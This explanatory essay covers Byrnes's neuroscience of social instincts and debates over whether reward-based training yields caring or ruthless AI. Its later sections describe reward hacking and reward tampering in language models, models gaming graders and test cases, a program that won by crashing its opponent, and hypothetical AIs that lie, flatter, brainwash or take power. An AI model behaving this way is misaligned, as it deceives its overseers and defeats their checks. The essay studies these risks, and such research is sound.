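Approval Reward lets Byrnes explain how a text message can trigger a punishment signal when nobody else is in the room. Reading the message brings the sender to mind, the world model represents the sender as displeased, and the circuit issues the punishment. In Byrnes's own example, an important person makes a puzzling remark, and an hour later the listener realises that it was a compliment. That thought alone triggers a reward at that moment.

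The arousal term is meant to explain why some people's approval matters more than others'. Byrnes's nine-year-old son worked tirelessly to make his parents laugh, but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him. Timing might also explain why sympathy and the wish for approval don't always go together. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but barely to a voice across the room would mostly get rewards when other people are thinking about her, so she would end up wanting admiration more than other people's happiness.

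Sympathy Reward doesn't reliably produce kindness. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, so people can feel better by thinking about something else, or by starting to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as not quite a person. Sympathy can also extend too far and make people worry about teddy bears. Byrnes finds it less puzzling that people avoid thinking about a suffering friend than that they ever pay attention to one. He explains this partly by Approval Reward, since people enjoy imagining that others will admire their compassion. This is plausible, but an account in which one reward can make up for another's failures is hard to refute with everyday examples.

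A reader of *Social drives 2*, the follow-up on Approval Reward, objected that approval explains why people follow norms but not why anyone would begin punishing others for harmless offences, such as unfashionable clothes. Punishment earns approval only where people already understand it as a sign of what the punisher values. Byrnes replied that ordinary conflicts come first. If two sisters want different dinners, each is making the other's evening worse, so each begins to treat the other as an enemy. Everyone learns from such quarrels that anger at a behaviour signals dislike of it, and people can then use anger to show an admired friend that they share her tastes. The reader found this plausible, but the explanation depends on what makes people switch from treating someone as a friend to treating them as an enemy, which Byrnes has not worked out.

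### How much of this has experimental support

Byrnes is most confident about the innate detectors and the short-term predictors. He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the readings of other people's feelings, but calls the particular social circuits speculative and at best oversimplified. Similarly, the abstract of the May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* lists visual detectors in the superior colliculus, supervised learning in the amygdala, and brainstem control of attention and learning rates among the ideas that neuroscience research supports. It presents its account of how these parts combine into social instincts as a sketch.

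Some basic parts of Byrnes's account are unconfirmed. He guesses that the conspecific flag is somewhere in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, and that two groups of cells that inhibit each other represent friend and enemy, much as separate groups represent hunger and fullness. As far as he knows, nobody has found the friend and enemy cells.

Animal experiments show that helping can be more than a reflex. In a 2015 study by Márquez and colleagues, rats chose the arm of a maze that benefited another rat. Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats free trapped companions, but only those they are friendly towards, as one would expect from a friend-or-enemy setting. Byrnes admits that neither result requires his circuit, since rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

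More recently, UCLA researchers found circuitry in mice that links caring for pups with comforting distressed adults, according to UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others*. A summary by Scientific Frontline (2026) reports that both activities released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Mice that spent more time looking after pups also spent more time comforting stressed companions. This is good evidence that innate reward circuitry contributes to care for others, at least in mice. But the dopamine results don't show that a mouse's brain represents what its companion feels, since a smell, a posture or the act of grooming could trigger the release, and they don't bear on Approval Reward.

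### Millidge's alternative: values learned from language

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, accepts much of this picture of the brain but thinks innate reward explains far less about human values. In his view, values are mainly linguistic concepts that people absorb from their culture by learning to predict what others say and do. Hunger and pain produce strong rewards, but someone who is fed and safe gets few clear signals about what to do next, so they plan using a learned idea of what one *should* do. Reward then attaches to concepts like "good" and "right" and spreads to whatever people regularly mention alongside them.

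Millidge's account would explain why political opinions come in bundles. If someone already approves of one policy and constantly hears it mentioned with another, the two move closer together in her world model and she begins to approve of the second as well, even if neither implies the other. The account also easily handles imitation and differences between cultures, which the juice example barely covers.

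Byrnes objected that a person who is neither hungry nor cold still gets innate rewards from other people, and that impressing one's friends is the same kind of behavior as eating when hungry. He also saw no reason to give words a special role, since people can value one meaning of a word and not another. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in general, which language shapes. He agreed that social status brings innate rewards, but doubted that these rewards directly explain nearly everything people do.

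Psychopathy is some evidence for Byrnes's account. He notes that some psychopaths seem to have almost no desire to be liked or admired, although they grow up hearing the same moral language as everyone else. But the compassion/spite circuit does not determine whether people will admire piety, thrift or courage, which clearly depends heavily on culture.

The two accounts could be combined, with culture teaching people what is admirable and Approval Reward making them want to be admired. Byrnes and Millidge would still disagree about how much a value depends on reward once someone has learned it. Byrnes holds that the brain soon unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward. Millidge thinks learned values can change, and can guide behavior, independently of the innate drives.

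## What the circuitry implies for aligning AI

Whether a learned value can outlast the rewards that produced it matters for AI as well as for people. Developers choose an AI's rewards, but they can't write a reward for everything they want it to care about.

### The hopeful inference

Shard theory suggests that developers may not have to write an exact statement of human values into an AI's rewards. Human reward circuitry responds to things like sugar and pain, yet most people grow up caring about friendship and justice. If crude rewards reliably produce such values in people, an AI's rewards need only strengthen the right thoughts at the right times. Developers, unlike parents, can also decide what the rewards are.

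Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the same argument about machines that shard theory makes about people who decline to wirehead. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, Turner expects the robot to care about putting trash away and to have little interest in pressing the button. He concludes that developers should stop searching for a reward function that would be safe to maximise and instead ask which rewards would build good motives.

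AXRP (2023), a podcast interview with Pope about shard theory, discusses whether superhuman AI would be a ruthless, coherent maximiser or a mishmash of desires that different situations activate. A mishmash could include concern for people, and Turner thinks an imperfect mixture could be good enough if that concern is strong.

### Why Byrnes expects a ruthless system

Byrnes accepts most of these premises and reaches a much darker conclusion. In *Two subsystems*, he sorts the innate drives that programmers could give a brain-like AGI into three categories:

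- drives it needs in order to become intelligent at all, such as curiosity
- the other drives that humans have, including the social ones
- drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

Developers have to supply the first kind of drive, and they will want to supply the third because it makes the system do their work. But an AI can be very capable without the second kind, social drives, and nobody knows how to write them, so by default developers will leave them out. Byrnes is a research fellow at Astera, where some of his colleagues are trying to build brain-like AGI. He reports that most people in groups with this goal either dismiss the risk of human extinction or think it is easy to avoid.

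He explains what he expects from such a system in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, published in February 2026. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) The argument has four steps:

1. An AI that can run an innovative company for years chooses actions that it would almost never hit on by chance, so there must be some explanation of how it finds them.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates people, or it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Byrnes calls the second "consequentialism".
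3. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know, so superintelligence requires consequentialism.
4. A search for whatever achieves an objective will turn up lies and threats whenever they work, and the AI will use them unless it also wants something that counts against them.

Byrnes illustrates the fourth step with a student project in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026). The student used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a program that played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. The program learned to request moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and won by default. Byrnes thinks a capable AI would exploit gentler objectives in the same way. It would take "it's good if the human is happy" as a reason to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" as "it's bad to get caught lying".

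By Byrnes's account, human brains also choose actions by reinforcement learning and search, yet most people are not ruthless. He attributes this to an unusual feature of the human reward function, which responds to thoughts as well as to outward results. For example, a person can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody has discovered. Programmers have little idea how to write a reward function like that. In 2025, Byrnes called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions.

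### Where the two inferences part

Byrnes agrees with Turner that reinforcement learning doesn't produce perfect maximisers of reward, so that point doesn't settle their dispute. An agent is ruthless if it doesn't care whether people live or die, even if it makes mistakes, has inconsistent preferences and wants something other than its reward. Having a mixture of desires doesn't help unless that concern is one of them. Byrnes notes that an AI devoted to paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one devoted to paperclips alone.

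Shard theory and Byrnes both hold that crude rewards lead people to care about each other, but they disagree about whether this suggests that crude rewards could do the same for an AI. Shard theory attributes people's concern for each other mainly to the general learning process. People are often thinking about other people when a reward arrives, so some of what it strengthens is concern for them. Byrnes attributes this concern to particular circuits, above all those for Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and thinks the same learning process would produce something else without them. If developers reward an AI whenever its supervisor smiles, he expects it to want smiles rather than to want to help, because the idea of a smile is easier to learn, occurs closer in time to the reward, and matches the reward more exactly.

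A toy calculation, not taken from either side, shows how the length of training can change what an AI values. Suppose the supervisor smiles in half of all episodes and is helped in half, and that smiling and being helped match (both happen or neither does) in 90% of episodes. The reward is 1 for a smile and 0 otherwise. The AI predicts the reward as a × (smile) + b × (help), starting with a and b at 0 and adjusting them to reduce its average error, with a step size of 0.1. After 50 steps, a is about 0.61 and b about 0.39, so the AI values both. After 600 steps, a is about 0.98 and b about 0.02.

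Suppose the AI can now choose between forcing a smile without helping and helping honestly, which earns a smile 90% of the time. After 50 training steps, honest help scores about 0.9 and the forced smile about 0.6. After 600 steps, the forced smile scores higher, at 0.98 to 0.90. The reward never changed, but the results fit the hopeful inference early in training and Byrnes's later.

Byrnes sees a dilemma in whether to stop an AI's reward learning early. If the AI keeps learning from the reward, it eventually finds situations in which the reward doesn't match what its designers intended. If it stops learning from the reward but keeps learning about the world, its concepts shift, and its old values may no longer mean what they did.

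Byrnes also suspects that he and shard theorists misunderstand each other because they have different algorithms in mind. Shard theorists often discuss systems that reward adjusts directly, without planning. He expects AGI to plan, and a planner that compares many options is far more likely to come across the forced smile.

### What Byrnes would build instead

Byrnes set out his current thinking in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026). He would copy only some human instincts, keeping Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but dropping their counterparts for enemies. He could drop those by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend". An AI without spite could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But in his theory, people recognise an emotion in others partly by having it themselves, so an AI might need a little spite, perhaps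 only during training.

An AI with sympathy alone would be disastrous, because it would want only to increase pleasure and might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by making the AI proud of being honest and of respecting what people want, but an AI that wants approval can also get it by flattery. Byrnes therefore hopes that pride in honesty can develop from something the AI already enjoys, as a man who loves wine may come to admire other wine lovers and be proud of his own expertise. An AI that hated confusion and loved understanding might similarly take pride in telling people the truth. He calls this a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", and it would advise people on how to deal with superintelligence. This is his favourite plan, though he expects it to fail. The weakest part is the step from enjoying the truth to sharing it honestly,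 since he is still unsure how that works even in people.

An implementation would need three ingredients:

1. The AI needs concepts of human emotions that code outside its world model can find. It could have such emotions itself, or it could learn the concepts by watching people, after which programmers would locate and label them. Byrnes leans towards the second.
2. The AI has to use these concepts when it notices or thinks about people. Detectors for faces and voices could direct its attention, and paying attention to people could itself be rewarding.
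3. Those thoughts have to trigger reward. Videos of people could be enough for sympathy, but approval requires live conversation, in which developers can choose whose approval counts.

Labelling concepts after the AI has learned them would avoid the difficulty in Turner's tree example, where programmers had to write the rule before training. Unlike genes, which have no access to a finished brain, programmers can inspect a trained network.

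Byrnes worries about which beings the AI would sympathise with, its "moral circle". If the circle is too small, the AI may be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria. If it is too large, the AI may use resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Good detectors wouldn't be enough, because motives also affect whom people empathise with. For example, someone who thinks of bees as automatons may start to care about them because friends do. Byrnes would tune the detectors to humans and let people's wishes determine how well animals are treated. He points out that most people want animals treated well when this requires no sacrifice, which offers animals little protection when it does.

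### Whether decency depends on equals

Byrnes's other main worry is that people behave well because others might catch and shame them. He is scrupulous about honesty, and when tempted to lie, he imagines being found out. A superintelligence could be certain that nobody would find out. If Approval Reward works only among people of similar power, it won't restrain an AI far more powerful than everyone else.

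Byrnes argues both sides in the notes and concludes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain setups. Some people care what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and they can't gain anything by manipulating a cartoon character. He also notices that he dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them. This suggests he cares about being honest, not just about what others think.

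These are reasonable points, but they rely heavily on introspection. Byrnes's historical example is Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in his view, stayed sane and humble. But Lee is a single case, and his power was not absolute. Parents are a better example. They have almost complete power over a newborn, who can't punish them, and most treat it well. Part of the reason may be that relatives and neighbours are watching, but the rodent experiments suggest that parental care also has its own circuitry. So people can behave decently toward someone far less powerful, but this gives no reason to expect the same of an AI that lacks such circuitry.

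### Whether evolution aligned people to social status

Another hopeful argument is that evolution made people want social status, although it failed to make them want as many descendants as possible. People pursue status with all their intelligence and in very different societies. If evolution could instil such an abstract goal, perhaps AI developers can too.

Byrnes replies that status, like most learned concepts, is too abstract for genes to specify. In his theory, Approval Reward produces the desire for status, but it also makes people seek credit, avoid blame, follow norms and take pride in themselves. None of these is merely a means to status, and people sometimes stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them for it.

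If he is right, the argument supports only the weaker claim that a fairly simple reward can reliably lead to a recognisable abstract goal. It doesn't show that a designer can choose such a goal in advance and install it, because observers called one of the results evolution's target only after looking at what people want. The weaker claim is mildly encouraging for developers, but status would be a terrible goal for a superintelligence, which could brainwash people into admiring it.

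### Whether safe motives have to be human-like

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI with alien motives can still be safe if it follows instructions in the situations that matter. Nobody would have to get its values exactly right, because it wouldn't be deciding the whole future.

Byrnes uses the human example because it is the only working one he has and people know a lot about how it fails, not because he treats human likeness as a goal in itself. He would be surprised if the best possible plan were copied from biology. He disagrees with Carlsmith's conclusion mainly because he doesn't know how to make a brain-like AGI follow instructions sincerely. If it wants people's immediate approval, it will flatter them, and if it wants their eventual approval, it may brainwash them. This objection is about training methods,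 and it has less force for systems that already follow instructions well.

Drawing on *Risk-Averse AIs* by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, a commenter on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggested a different kind of unhuman motive. An AI that strongly prefers a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world could be safe whatever else it wants. Byrnes replied with an example in which a rival's superintelligence will destroy everyone unless it is stopped. The AI has a 50% chance of preventing this if it rebels, and a chance X if it gives honest advice, since people may not listen. Because ruling the world is worth at least as much to the AI as a small payment, honest advice can be the better choice only if X is above 50%. This is a strong objection for emergencies of this kind, but it doesn't show that risk aversion is useless in ordinary circumstances.

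### Whether any of this applies to language models

Byrnes's argument is about brain-like AGI, and he thinks today's language models are mostly a different case. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), he argues that they get most of their abilities from predicting text that people wrote. He says reinforcement learning comes later, usually on problems whose answers a computer can check, and mostly makes the models better at choosing among methods they already know.

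He illustrates the difference with invented numbers. Suppose a random program would complete a task once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Imitation raises the chance of success to 0.1%, or about 322 doublings, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%, or only about ten more. Those last ten doublings make the model useful, but most of what it can do comes from imitation. On this view, language models also get much of their decency from imitating people, and further reinforcement learning gradually dilutes it.

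One reader objected that we learn little about safety by counting information this way, because a model's goals might take up very little information and still matter more than everything it knows about a topic like pastry shops. The objection seems right, and Byrnes admits that nobody knows how fast the dilution happens. His claim that imitation can't lead to superintelligence is also harder to defend now that language models have solved open problems in mathematics. He replies that mathematicians can understand those solutions with concepts they already have, whereas people built all of mathematics from nothing.

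### Experiments on whether models pursue reward itself

Turner returned to his 2022 claim in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. Language models often cheat on programming tasks, for instance by writing in the answers the tests expect. Turner calls this specification gaming and distinguishes it from trying to maximise the reward signal. In the experiment *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, the AI company Anthropic gradually trained the model Claude on tasks that might lead it to tamper with its own reward function. Claude tampered with the function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

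But Turner withdrew one of his main arguments. He had reasoned that an AI would form other values before it had any concept of reward, as a baby does. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can occur early and grow stronger. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts it won't arise spontaneously.

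Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tested something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that the grader, the program that scores answers, rewards a certain coding style while the user or OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The "grader gap" is the rate at which the first copy uses the style minus the rate at which the second does. If the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

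The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while comparisons that didn't involve a grader stayed fairly flat and near zero. The researchers also tested honesty, using a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, they applied it to an open OpenAI model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. A second, weaker cheater, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less.

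These results count against the more comforting reading of Turner's essay, that reinforcement learning would mostly strengthen thoughts about the task. When asked for a random odd number, a late version of one model noticed stray text suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. Turner's essay defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task, and this answer is a small instance of that choice. But Højmark and colleagues did not test whether the models would tamper with their reward. Their measure also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

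Rewarding only good behaviour may not prevent a model from learning to cheat. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), Turner and his co-authors prompted a model to cheat on programming tasks, discarded the dishonest solutions, and trained the model on the rest without that prompt. It then cheated more than before. Half of the reasoning traces in the training data mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. The model was trained to imitate selected examples, not by reinforcement learning, but the result fits Turner's view that training strengthens the thoughts behind an action as well as the action.
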